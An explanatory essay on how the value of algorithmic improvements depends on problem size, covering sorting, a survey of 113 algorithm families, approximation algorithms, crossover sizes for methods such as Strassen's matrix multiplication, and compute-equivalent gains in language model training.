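# How the Measured Value of an Algorithmic Improvement Depends on Problem Size, in Classical Computing and Machine Learning

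## What does it mean to say that a new algorithm is so many times better?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as putting a list of names in alphabetical order or finding the shortest route between two towns. Most practical problems can be solved by several algorithms, and a newer one often reaches the same answer in fewer steps. Computer scientists usually state the improvement as a single factor, such as ten or a thousand times faster. Machine learning researchers do the same when they estimate how much less computation it now takes to train a language model of a given quality, and some forecasts of AI progress depend on those estimates.

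For many improvements, the factor depends on the size of the problem. Sorting is the standard example. An old method needs about n² operations to sort n items, and a newer one needs about n log₂ n. The newer method needs about 100 times fewer operations for a thousand items, and about 33 million times fewer for a billion.

### Counting operations

The problem size, n, is the amount of input that an algorithm must handle. For sorting, it is the number of items in the list. The cost of an algorithm is the number of elementary operations it performs, such as comparing two items or reading one from memory. In 1947, Alan Turing proposed a similar measure, which counts how often a process applies each elementary operation and then weights the counts. Sedgewick and Wayne quote his remark at the end of their Princeton lecture slides, *Analysis of Algorithms*.

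The old sorting method is insertion sort, which goes through the list and moves each item back past earlier ones until it is in place, much as a card player arranges a hand. In the worst case, the second item passes one other, the third passes two, and the last of n items passes n − 1. Passing an item takes one comparison, so the sort takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons in total, or 499,500 for 1,000 items.

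The newer method, merge sort, halves the list repeatedly until every piece holds one item, then merges neighbouring pieces into longer sorted ones. Each round of merging handles all n items once. The number of rounds is how many times n can be halved before reaching 1, which is the base-2 logarithm of n, written log₂ n. It is about 10 for a thousand items, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. The total is therefore about n log₂ n steps.

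Exact counts are tedious, so computer scientists shorten them. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of sorting 1,000 file names in 0.5(n² + n) operations, which an algorithm designer would write as O(n²), read "order n squared". This asymptotic notation keeps the term that grows fastest and drops everything else, including constant factors. Strictly, O gives only an upper bound on growth, while the related symbol Θ, which Sedgewick and Wayne prefer, bounds it from above and below. Dropping the smaller term does little harm, since at n = 1,000 it contributes 500 operations out of 500,500. Dropping the one-half matters more, because it doubles the remaining term at every size.

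The notation preserves the growth rate, which can be estimated by timing a program. Sedgewick and Wayne timed one that checks every possible triple in a list of numbers to see whether the three add up to zero. It took 0.21 seconds on 1,000 numbers and 199.3 seconds on 10,000. A list ten times longer took about 950 times as long, close to the thousandfold increase that n³ growth predicts. They model such timings as a power law, T(n) = a × n^b. The exponent b comes from the algorithm and doesn't change with the machine. The coefficient a also depends on the machine and its software, and by their figures it is about 10,000 times smaller on a recent MacBook than on a VAX computer of the 1970s.

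### The speedup function

Divide the operations that the old algorithm needs by the operations that the new one needs, and leave the answer as a function of n. That is the speedup function, and it is the ratio that Sherry and Thompson use in their survey of 113 families of algorithms. For the two sorting methods it simplifies nicely:

S(n) = n² / (n log₂ n) = n / log₂ n

| Items to sort (n) | Old method, n² | New method, n log₂ n | Speedup |
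|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | about 20 million | about 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | about 30 billion | about 33 million |

The speedup is proportional to n / log n, so it almost doubles each time the list doubles in length. Other problems show the same pattern. Multiplying two polynomials of degree n by the school method takes on the order of n² operations, and the fast Fourier transform, which much of modern signal processing relies on, reduces that to the order of n log n. The speedups would therefore match those in the table, up to a constant factor.

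The constants do matter to anyone who wants the actual factor. For a million items, the bare formula gives a ratio of 50,000 between insertion sort and merge sort, but teaching materials that include the constants give smaller ones. Washington State University course notes count 2n² instructions for insertion sort and about a billion in total for merge sort, a ratio of 2,000. Estimates from Taylor University give 2.8 hours for insertion sort and one second for merge sort on a home computer, a ratio of roughly 10,000. The three ratios differ because each assumes a different amount of work per step. Changing that amount multiplies every row of the table by the same number, so the last column still grows down the table.

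Because the speedup grows without limit, it eventually exceeds any fixed advantage in hardware. Emory University's lecture notes *What's more important* compare merge sort with insertion sort running on a machine a million times faster, and conclude that which one finishes first depends on the input size. If merge sort takes n log₂ n steps and insertion sort takes n², the ratio between them, n / log₂ n, passes one million at about 25 million items. Merge sort on the slower machine finishes first only for inputs larger than that.

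### Same problem, or same budget

The comparisons so far use the fixed-problem measure, which is how much less work the new algorithm needs to solve the same problem. The fixed-budget measure, which is how much larger a problem the new algorithm can handle with the same budget, is arguably closer to how people behave. *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?*, a chapter of Virginia Tech's OpenDSA textbook, observes that most people who buy a faster computer use it to run a bigger problem rather than to run the same problem faster.

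Adelphi University's *Growth Rates* lists the largest problem that a machine performing a billion operations per second can solve. The first three rows below come from its table. The last row and the ratios follow by arithmetic.

| Budget in operations | Largest n at n² | Largest n at n log₂ n | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ (a microsecond) | 31 | 140 | 4.5 |
| 10⁶ (a millisecond) | 1,000 | 62,746 | 63 |
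| 10⁹ (a second) | 31,623 | about 40 million | about 1,250 |
| 10¹² (17 minutes) | 1 million | about 29 billion | about 29,000 |

So the fixed-budget measure also depends on scale, and it gives a different figure from the fixed-problem measure. With 10¹² operations, insertion sort can sort a million items. Merge sort is 50,000 times faster on a list of that length, but with the same 10¹² operations it can sort a list only 29,000 times longer. The second figure is smaller because merge sort needs more operations per item as the list grows, with 20 rounds of merging at a million items and 35 at 29 billion.

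On the 29-billion-item list, insertion sort would need about 26,000 years on the same machine, against 17 minutes for the new method. That gives a third figure, a speedup of 830 million, but it describes nobody's gain well, since nobody would have attempted that list with insertion sort. Someone who keeps sorting a million items gets a 50,000-fold speedup, while someone who uses the same computing time as before to sort longer lists can sort 29,000 times as many items.

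Sherry and Thompson chose the fixed-problem measure for their survey because the other measure requires an assumption about how much computing power the user has. The fixed-problem measure instead requires an assumption about the problem size, n.

### Constant-factor gains and exponent gains

Some improvements reduce the number of operations by the same factor at every problem size. If a programmer halves the operations in each step of an algorithm, the program needs half as many operations whether it processes ten items or ten billion. This is a constant-factor gain, and it has the same effect as a faster computer. An exponent gain changes how the number of operations grows with problem size, so the improvement factor increases as the problem gets larger.

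The difference is easiest to see on a log-log plot, a graph on which equal steps along either axis multiply the quantity by the same factor. Taking logarithms of T = a × n^b gives log T = log a + b log n, a straight line with slope b, and a affects only its height. University of Washington course notes plot n², 2n², 3n² and 0.002n³ this way. On ordinary axes it is hard to tell which curves are quadratic and which is cubic. On log-log axes the three quadratics become parallel lines of slope 2, and the cubic crosses them with slope 3. Doubling the problem size multiplies the work by four on a line of slope 2 and by eight on a line of slope 3.

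A constant-factor gain therefore lowers the line and keeps its slope. An exponent gain tilts it, and the old and new lines move apart towards the right. The vertical gap between the lines at a given n is the speedup. The horizontal gap at a given number of operations is the fixed-budget measure. (The line for n log₂ n bends very slightly. Its average slope between a thousand and a billion items is 1.08, so the move from insertion sort to merge sort is nearly a drop in exponent from 2 to 1.)

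When running time is fixed, how much a constant-factor speedup increases the size of problem that can be solved depends on the algorithm, not on n. OpenDSA gives the example of a computer ten times faster. A linear algorithm can then handle a problem ten times as large, but an algorithm with n² growth can handle one only about 3.16 (√10) times as large. An algorithm whose running time doubles with every added item goes from 13 items to 16, or from 1,000 to 1,003. A table from Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook, reproduced in UBC's *Computer Science CS211*, covers a machine a thousand times faster. There, the n² algorithm can handle a problem 31.6 times as large, and the doubling algorithm can handle about ten more items.

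An improvement in an algorithm's exponent can be small. Sherry and Thompson count a change from O(n^2.9) to O(n^2.8) as progress. If the constants stay the same, this change makes the algorithm n^0.1 times faster, which is a factor of about 2 when n is a thousand, 4 when it is a million and 8 when it is a billion. A constant-factor speedup of 5 would be better on every problem smaller than about ten million. The size at which the algorithm with the better growth rate becomes faster is called the crossover size, and it can be much larger than the problems people actually have.

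### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A trained language model can be better or worse, but it can't be simply right or wrong the way a sorted list can. Researchers comparing two training methods therefore need a substitute for "the same answer", and they mostly use loss.

Developers build a language model in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a predictor on a very large body of data. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training raises the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. Loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities on text that the model has not seen. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. With natural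 logarithms, a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, the score of a guess spread evenly over ten tokens.

Loss is a limited measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which rewards teach a model to write code or solve science problems. Comparing losses on different texts also means little, since some text is easier to predict. OpenAI's published record avoids that problem by scoring 13 models on one fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss on this set has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

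Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute, well spent, gives lower loss, and a scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts one from the other. The usual form is

L(C) = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the floor at 1.9 for their data and measured an exponent α of 0.093 for a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models. That is a very shallow curve. Doubling the compute removes about 6% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes roughly 1,700 times the compute.

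After the floor is subtracted from the loss, a scaling law is again a straight line on log-log axes, but it slopes down and has training compute instead of problem size on the horizontal axis. The value of a better training method is then naturally measured by the horizontal gap between the old and new methods' lines, which shows how many times more compute the old method needs to reach the same loss. Researchers call this the compute-equivalent gain. An improvement is scale-independent if the lines are parallel, since the gain is then the same at every scale, and scale-dependent if they diverge. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same distinction for a line that relates a model's capabilities to the logarithm of its training compute. Its main estimate assumes that progress only shifts the line, and an appendix considers what happens if progress changes the slope.

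Gundlach and colleagues found diverging lines in at least one important case, when they compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach the stricter target of 2.5 above it.

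## How much do measured gains in classical algorithms depend on problem size?

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas better algorithms had raised computing performance far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came from one kind of problem, linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints such as budgets and capacities. Sherry and Thompson retell the example in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an early draft of their survey. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

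That is one model at one size, but the finished survey covers 113 problems and evaluates almost all of them at sizes of a thousand, a million and a billion.

### How the survey works

Sherry and Thompson used the courses at 20 leading computer science departments to identify 11 subfields, from cryptography to bioinformatics. For each subfield, they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s where one existed, 57 in all, and listed the problems covered. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms that solve each problem. Algorithms that solve the same problem form a family. The average family has eight algorithms, while comparison sorting has 18.

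Most of those algorithms don't count as improvements, because an improvement must lower the growth rate of the worst-case cost, which is the number of operations an algorithm needs on the least favourable input of a given size. The average family has had 1.44 such improvements since its first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson chose the worst case because it requires no assumption about which inputs people have, and because most papers report it. They included only exact algorithms, which guarantee the correct or optimal answer. This excludes approximate methods and tasks with no exactly right answer, such as finding the edges in a photograph. Saving memory or spreading the same work over more processors doesn't count as an improvement either.

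Under this rule, a constant-factor gain doesn't count because it leaves the growth rate unchanged, so the value of every improvement in the data rises with n. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate what share of all algorithmic progress depends on problem size, but we can use it to see how much the choice of size matters for improvements that do depend on it.

The improvement from algorithm i to algorithm j is the speedup function:

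Improvement = Operations_i(n) / Operations_j(n)

To compare families of different ages with each other and with hardware, Sherry and Thompson turn this into an average yearly rate:

Yearly improvement = (Operations_i(n) / Operations_j(n))^(1/t) − 1

Here t is the number of years over which the family could have improved, counted from 1940 at the earliest. Otherwise, an algorithm from ancient Greece would have an improvement rate close to zero however much it improved later.

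If a family of algorithms began at n² and is now at n log₂ n, as sorting is, and t is 70 years, then speedups of about 100, 50,000 and 33 million at a thousand, a million and a billion items become yearly rates of 6.8%, 17% and 28%. The rates look much closer together than the speedups because taking the 70th root shrinks large differences. Over 50 years, though, 6% a year multiplies performance by 18, and 28% a year by about 230,000.

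The rate also depends on the family's age. The same improvement at a million items would average 36% a year if it were spread over 35 years instead of 70. Algorithms also tend to improve in rare, large steps, and a family's average yearly rate falls in the years between them. For example, the maximum subarray problem asks for the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander proposed it in 1977 with a brute-force n³ solution and soon found an n² one. Michael Shamos then got it down to n log n, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes about n steps. At a million items, going from n³ to n² alone cuts the number of steps by a factor of a million. Any method has to read the whole list, so nobody can improve the growth rate further, and the family's average yearly rate of improvement falls a little every year.

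### The results at three sizes

For hardware, Sherry and Thompson use SPECInt, a benchmark of processor speed on tasks that mostly involve whole numbers, over the years 1978 to 2017. The early draft puts the total gain since 1978 at 50,000 times, which works out at about 32% a year. They left out three of the 113 families because the cost formulas of the early and late algorithms were too different to compare. The other 110 gave these results:

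| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

For the median family, algorithmic improvement overtakes hardware improvement only at a problem size of about 1.06 trillion. Inputs that large exist (a trillion eight-byte numbers fill eight terabytes), but few people work with them. The median rates are very close to those in the worked example above, so a typical family in this survey has improved about as much as it would have by going from n² to n log n over a lifetime.

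Sherry and Thompson show the effect most directly with nearest-neighbour search, the problem of finding the stored point closest to a given one. The total improvement is about 15 times for n = 100 stored points and about 4 million times for n = 10⁸, so a single figure for progress is valid only for a particular n. Both improvements fit n / log₂ n, the ratio of the work needed to check every point to the work needed by a search that discards a large part of the remaining points at each step.

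Results across the whole table change less than that. The speedup from a better growth rate rises with n, so a family that improved faster than hardware at a thousand items should also have done so at a billion. If so, 18% of families improved faster than hardware at all three sizes and 57% at none. For the remaining 25%, whether algorithms or processors improved faster depends on the size chosen between a thousand and a billion.

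Most of the 18% improved enormously. Sherry and Thompson found that 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year. The first algorithms for these problems took exponential time, so each added item multiplied the work. Someone later found a polynomial algorithm, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n. MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve?* compares exponential growth to guessing the combination of a lock. One ten-digit dial takes at most ten tries, four dials take up to 10,000, and fifty would take far too many to try. The naive method for building the best possible binary search tree (a structure for looking things up quickly) also takes exponential time. In 1971, Donald Knuth published a cubic method, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker published one that takes about n log n steps.

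Families like that beat hardware at every size in the table. Without their 14%, the share that beats hardware through ordinary polynomial improvements is about 4% at a thousand items, 16% at a million and 29% at a billion. These polynomial improvements account for nearly all of the survey's dependence on size.

A different hardware baseline would also change the table. Processor speed rose by about 50% a year between 1986 and 2002, but by the late 2010s it was rising by only a few percent a year. Even the median family's 6% at a thousand items looks competitive with that recent pace, although this compares an average over many decades with a few slow years.

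### Why almost half of the families show no gain at any size

Just under half of the families show little or no improvement even at a billion items. If nobody has found an algorithm with a better growth rate for a family, the old and new formulas are the same, so their ratio is 1 for any n.

Some families show that result because their first algorithm was already as good as possible, for instance by doing little more than reading the input once. Liu (2021) found in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* that 64% of the same 113 families now have an algorithm that matches the best growth rate any method could achieve, though many of them, like sorting, reached that rate through later improvements. Other families may show the same result because they have received little attention.

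A third group of problems is still too hard to solve at large sizes. About 31% of families began with an exponential algorithm, and if the 14% with enormous gains are the ones that later got non-exponential algorithms, roughly 17% did not. Researchers have found better exponential algorithms for some of these, but Sherry and Thompson score such improvements as zero because the problem is still "too large to do". In their example, an algorithm improves from 2^(2n) steps to 2^n. At a billion items, that reduces the number of steps by a factor of 2 to the power of a billion, but the new algorithm still can't finish on any computer.

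That rule is sensible for a thousand items or more, but it hides real gains on small problems. With 30 items, a machine that performs a billion operations a second takes about 37 years to run 2^(2n) steps and about one second to run 2^n steps. People do solve hard problems of this size, and for them the improvement is a billionfold speedup, though it counts as no gain at all three sizes in the survey. Usually, small problems gain least, but here the pattern is reversed.

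### What else the method builds in

Sherry and Thompson's formulas leave out leading constants, which would inflate the results if algorithms with better growth rates usually had larger constants. To check, they tried to count the steps for the first and last algorithm in each family. Only 11% of the papers report such counts, so they worked out many of the others from pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Counting sort, for example, has four loops that each run through the data once, which makes 4n steps. They could do this for 65% of the families. At a problem size of a million, including the constants barely changed the improvement. The families that went from exponential to polynomial time were too far off the scale to plot, but their constants fell by 28% on average.

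The check is good evidence for those 65% but weaker evidence for the rest. A complicated algorithm is both harder to count and more likely to have a large constant, as Sherry and Thompson acknowledge. The known case is matrix multiplication, where the methods with the best growth rates have constants so large that nobody seems to have used them in practice.

An error in the constants would also matter more on small problems. Suppose the n log n algorithm in the worked example above needs four times as many operations as its formula gives. At a thousand items, the speedup drops from 100 to 25, and the yearly rate from 6.8% to 4.7%. At a billion items, the rate drops only from 28% to about 26%. So constants affect the top row of the table most and the bottom row least.

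Measured gains also depend on what n counts. For a list, n is the number of items, but computer scientists usually describe a square matrix by the length of its side, N. Sherry and Thompson always use the size of the input, so an N by N matrix has n = N², and the standard way to multiply two matrices takes N³, or n^1.5, steps. This makes matrix algorithms look less improved at a given n than they would if n were the side length. For example, a new method that takes N^2.8 steps saves a factor of N^0.2. That is about 16 for a matrix with a side of a million, but about 4 for a matrix with a million entries, whose side is a thousand. Someone who reads "n = 1 million" and pictures the larger matrix will underestimate its gain by a factor of four.

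The early draft used the side of the matrix instead. Of its 128 families, 17%, 30% and 45% were ahead of hardware, with the same three median rates and a crossing point of 1.23 trillion. The overall results are therefore not very sensitive to this convention, although the list of families also changed, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

Graph problems need one more assumption, the ratio of links to points, because an algorithm's running time can depend on each differently and graphs of the same total size can have different ratios. Sherry and Thompson set the ratio, for example at five links per point, by averaging the typical values from at least three research papers on the problem. At the same n, the speedup could be quite different for a graph with many more links per point.

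### Approximation algorithms

Many users don't need an exact answer. A delivery company can live with a route that is slightly too long. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, surveyed how much speed people can gain by accepting some error. Their 118 problems are an updated version of the 2021 list, and they use a similar yearly rate:

Yearly improvement = (r_e / r_a)^(1/t) − 1

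Here r_e is the number of steps the best exact algorithm needs, r_a is the number the best approximation algorithm needs to keep its error within a chosen tolerance, and t is the number of years since the problem's first algorithm. They computed the rate at the same three problem sizes and at four tolerances, from an error of at most 0.1 to no limit on error.

About 85 to 90% of the problems show no noticeable speedup in any of the twelve combinations, while several show growth of more than 1,000% a year. Only about 10% of the problems change growth-rate category as size or tolerance increases, and no category gains or loses more than 5%. Problem size seems to matter much less here than in the survey of exact algorithms.

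Most of the difference comes from problems with no approximation algorithm that can be compared. Li and colleagues found no approximation algorithms for 60 of the 118 problems. Some of these are yes-or-no questions, for which it is hard to say what an almost correct answer would be. Another 30 have only algorithms that solve the wrong variant of the problem, or whose speed or error nobody has analysed. These 90 problems score zero at every size, which leaves 28 to compare.

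The studies also use different baselines. Sherry and Thompson measure from the first algorithm in the family, which was often brute force, while Li and colleagues measure from the best exact algorithm, which already includes decades of improvements such as the one from n² to n log n. The further gain from approximation can be quite small. For example, many exact methods for finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network with V points need about V³ steps. A 1999 method, whose answers are at most 2 links too long, needs about V^2.5 × √(log V). By these formulas, it saves a factor of about 10 on a thousand points and about 220 on a million. The saving clearly grows with size, but over several decades it amounts to a modest yearly rate, and faster exact algorithms sometimes catch up with such gains.

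Problems with no known polynomial-time exact algorithm are at the other extreme. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Every known exact method takes exponential time or worse, while an approximate one takes about n³ steps and returns a route at most 1.5 times as long as the best. If the exact method takes 2^n steps, the speedup is about 10²⁴ at 100 stops and about 10²⁹² at 1,000. Li and colleagues' categories don't show this dependence on size, because the smallest size they tested was 1,000, where the speedup already amounts to far more than 1,000% a year. The problem is therefore in their top category at all three sizes.

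The approximation survey's result is easy to misread because the share of problems in each category barely changes with n, even though the speedup for some of those problems changes by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Sherry and Thompson found a large middle group of polynomial improvements that overtake hardware gains somewhere between a thousand and a billion items. The approximation survey has very few problems in that middle group.

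The share of problems with intermediate gains looks larger if one leaves out the problems without approximation algorithms. Algorithm Wiki, the online database that grew out of the 2021 survey, carries the abstract of an earlier thesis on approximation by Jeffrey Li. Among problems with both exact and approximate algorithms, Li found that about a sixth had immensely large yearly gains from approximation and about half had minimal ones. The choice of problem size would presumably matter most for the remaining third.

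Size can also affect whether an approximation is good enough to use. The set cover problem is to pick as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Its fast approximation algorithms run in quadratic time, but their guaranteed error grows with the logarithm of the number of elements. With natural logarithms, that is a factor of about 7 at a thousand elements and 14 at a million. Someone who can accept up to ten times the minimum number of sets can therefore rely on the guarantee at a thousand elements but not at a million, and may lose the speedup on the larger problem.

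How much problem size matters depends on the hardware trend used for comparison. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) applied the 2021 method to the working memory that algorithms need on the same 118 problems. Nearly 80% of the families had not improved since their first algorithm. Those that had improved beat the growth in memory access speed at all three problem sizes. By the paper's estimate, that growth has been only 3% a year since 2000, while reducing memory use from n to a constant amount over 50 years comes to about 15% a year even at a thousand items. Had the threshold been 32%, like the one for processors, whether these families beat it would have depended on problem size.

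### Formulas evaluated at a chosen size

None of these surveys timed a program. They calculated speedups by putting a value of n into formulas for the number of operations, and they used the same value for every algorithm family, whether or not anyone would run those algorithms on an input that large. At a billion items, an improvement from n³ to n² counts as a billionfold gain. On a machine that performs a billion operations a second, the old algorithm would take 32 billion years and the new one about 32 years. Sherry and Thompson treat a change between two exponential algorithms as worthless when neither can finish, but they give full credit for changes between polynomial algorithms that are nearly as impractical.

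Worst-case formulas can also make a problem look harder than it is in practice. Sherry and Thompson note that problems that take exponential time, such as the travelling salesman problem, are often infeasible at a size of 100, which is consistent with the formulas. But Li and colleagues cite an exact solution for a tour of 85,900 stops, which took 136 years of processor time and an analysis tailored to that one set of stops.

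## Do working programs show the gains that the formulas predict?

On a real machine, the speedup from a new algorithm is often smaller than the formulas predict, and sometimes the new algorithm is slower than the old one. Other programs have improved far more than any formula predicts. The case where the new algorithm is slower is the easiest to analyse, because a little algebra gives the problem size at which it should become faster.

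### The crossover size

Suppose the old algorithm costs c₁n^a operations and the new one costs c₂n^b, with b smaller than a. The new one is cheaper when c₂n^b < c₁n^a. Dividing both sides by c₁n^b leaves c₂/c₁ < n^(a−b), so the new algorithm wins when

n > (c₂/c₁)^(1/(a−b))

The right-hand side is the crossover size. Call c₂/c₁ the new algorithm's handicap and a − b the exponent gap. The gap sits in the denominator of a power, so a small gap pushes the crossover up very quickly:

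| Exponent gap | Handicap of 2 | Handicap of 5 | Handicap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.193 | 37 | about 4,200 | about 155,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 | about 10 million | 10 billion |

Rob Pike's rule for programmers, reprinted in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), is that "Fancy algorithms are slow when N is small, and N is usually small."

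The crossover is higher still when the two growth rates differ by less than a factor of log n. Dijkstra's algorithm of 1959 finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other. On a network of n points with only a few links per point, it takes about n log n steps. In 2025 Duan and colleagues published a method that takes about n (log n)^(2/3). It is faster only when log₂ n exceeds the cube of its handicap, the ratio of its constant factor to that of Dijkstra's algorithm. Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025) calculated in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm* that the crossover is at 256 points for a handicap of 2, about 10³⁸ for a handicap of 5, and about 10³⁰¹ for a handicap of 10.

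They then wrote the new method in C++ and compared its speed with that of Dijkstra's algorithm on random networks, grids and US road maps. Dijkstra's algorithm was generally three to four times faster. On the largest random networks, with about 34 million points, it took 22 seconds and the new method took 84. They estimate that the new method would need far more than 10⁶⁷ points to be faster, which corresponds to a handicap of at least six. The ratio between the two times was lowest, at 2.8, on networks of 131,072 points and rose to 3.8 at 34 million, although the formula predicts that it should shrink steadily with size. The rise is perhaps because the larger networks no longer fit in the processor's fast memory.

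### Strassen's method on paper

Matrix multiplication has a gap of 0.193, and researchers have been measuring it for half a century. The standard method multiplies two N × N matrices in 2N³ − N² operations, because each of the N² entries of the product takes N multiplications and N − 1 additions.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. Both his method and the standard one can divide each matrix into four blocks of half the side. The standard method then does eight block multiplications and four block additions, while Strassen's does seven multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions. One of the seven products, for example, is the sum of two blocks of the first matrix times the sum of two blocks of the second, and it is used in two different blocks of the answer. Multiplying two N×N blocks takes on the order of N³ operations and adding them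 takes only N², so on a large enough matrix, saving one multiplication outweighs the 14 extra additions.

Huss-Lederman, Jacobson and colleagues (1996), in *Implementation of Strassen's Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication*, give the count for one round of this, with the standard method doing the seven smaller products:

7 × [2(N/2)³ − (N/2)²] + 18 × (N/2)² = (7/4)N³ + (11/4)N²

This is less than 2N³ − N² when (15/4)N² < (1/4)N³, or N > 15. At N = 16 the saving is 0.8%, with 7,872 operations instead of 7,936. At N = 1,000 it is 12.3%, and it can never exceed 12.5%.

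Larger savings come from treating each of the seven products the same way, then each of their seven, and so on. Recursing all the way down to single numbers gives a total of about 7N^2.807, since log₂ 7 is 2.807. The leading constant has risen from 2 to 7, a handicap of 3.5, and the crossover formula gives N of about 670. So the pure version of Strassen's method loses to the standard one on matrices forty times wider than those on which a single round already wins. Programs therefore recurse only until the blocks are small and then switch to the standard method. For a matrix of side 256, Huss-Lederman and colleagues calculate that switching at the best point cuts the operation count by 38%. (They use a variant due to Winograd with 15 additions, for which the count says to stop recursing at a side of 12.)

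### Strassen's method on real machines

No machine that anyone has timed switches over anywhere near 16.

| Machine | Side at which one round starts to win |
|---|---|
| Operation count only | 16 |
| Cray C90, 1996 | 129 |
| IBM RS/6000, 1996 | 199 |
| Cray T3D, 1996 | 325 |
| One core of an Intel processor, programs before 2016 | about 2,000 |
| The same, 2016 program | about 500 |
| Nvidia V100 graphics processor, earlier program | 7,168 |
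| The same, 2020 program | 1,536 |

The first three measurements are from Huss-Lederman and colleagues, who say that operation counts are not accurate enough for tuning real code. The Intel figures are from Huang, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with BLIS*. The Nvidia figures are from Huang, Yu and van de Geijn (2020), in *Strassen's Algorithm Reloaded on GPUs*. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) lists seven other programs, with thresholds from 896 to 20,000.

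Most of the difference comes from moving data. A processor works quickly only on numbers already in its cache, a small store of fast memory, and fetching them from main memory is slow. A tuned library routine for the standard method copies blocks of the matrices into the cache in the order it needs them, then uses each number many times before fetching the next batch. For each of Strassen's extra additions, the program fetches two numbers, adds them and writes back the result, using each number only once.

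The V100 can do about 15.7 trillion operations a second, but its main memory supplies only 900 billion bytes a second. Adding a pair of four-byte numbers and storing the sum moves 12 bytes, which takes as long as about 200 arithmetic operations. One round of Strassen saves N³/4 operations and needs about 4.5N² for matrix additions. If each of those additions takes as long as 200 operations, the break-even side rises from about 18 (ignoring the smaller terms) to about 3,600. This crude estimate falls between the two measured values for the chip, and is much closer to them than the estimate from the operation count alone.

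The two programs by Huang and colleagues lower the crossover by doing the additions during the copying that the standard routine already does, which avoids most of the extra memory accesses. The gains remain modest. On the V100, one round gives a speedup of up to 1.11, against a theoretical maximum of 1.14. Two rounds give 1.19 out of a possible 1.31, and help only when the matrix side exceeds 7,680.

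Improving the old method's code also raises the crossover, because lowering c₁ raises the handicap. In 2010 the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher wrote in a blog comment that his students implement Strassen's method every year and find a crossover in the tens. They write the standard method as three nested loops. Other commenters replied that a tuned version of the standard method runs about ten times faster than that, and one calculated that a tenfold speedup would move the crossover to 155,201. Both sides were right about the program they had in mind, since the gain from Strassen's method depends on how much work has gone into the standard method's code.

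Above the crossover, running time grows at about the rate the formula predicts, but the speedup is smaller than the ideal. In the 1996 timings, each doubling of the matrix side multiplied the running time by a factor within 10% of the predicted 7, compared with 8 for the standard method. On the IBM machine, four rounds at a side of 1,600 cut the time from 72.2 to 54.1 seconds, a speedup of 1.33, while the ideal for four rounds is (8/7)⁴, or 1.71.

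*Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (Dayton and Baker, 2026) shows how much memory can matter relative to the exponent. Its method recurses on only four of Strassen's seven products and computes the other three in the standard way. If x is the cost relative to the standard method, each round of recursion replaces x with x/2 + 3/8, which approaches 75%. The method still takes on the order of N³ operations, so Sherry and Thompson's rule would not count it as an improvement. But its working memory stays at 2.25N² numbers at any recursion depth, while that of a straightforward Strassen program grows by a factor of 1.75 with each round. With three rounds, the method takes 80% of the standard library's time. Over the range tested, it also beats the paper's ordinary Strassen program, despite that program's lower exponent, and its advantage grows with the size of the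 matrix.

### Galactic algorithms

Some crossovers occur at sizes larger than any input anyone could have. *Galactic Algorithms* (Lipton, 2010) uses that name, which Ken Regan suggested, for algorithms with excellent growth rates that nobody runs. Mitzenmacher commented on this post because it listed Strassen's method as one of them. The measured crossovers show that Strassen's method doesn't belong on the list. The later matrix methods probably do, including the one with an exponent of 9/4 that OpenAI published in October 2026, at least until someone finds versions with small constants.

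Multiplying whole numbers is a more extreme example. The school method takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Strassen found a method that takes about n log n log log n steps, and conjectured that n log n was possible. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021) proved that it is.

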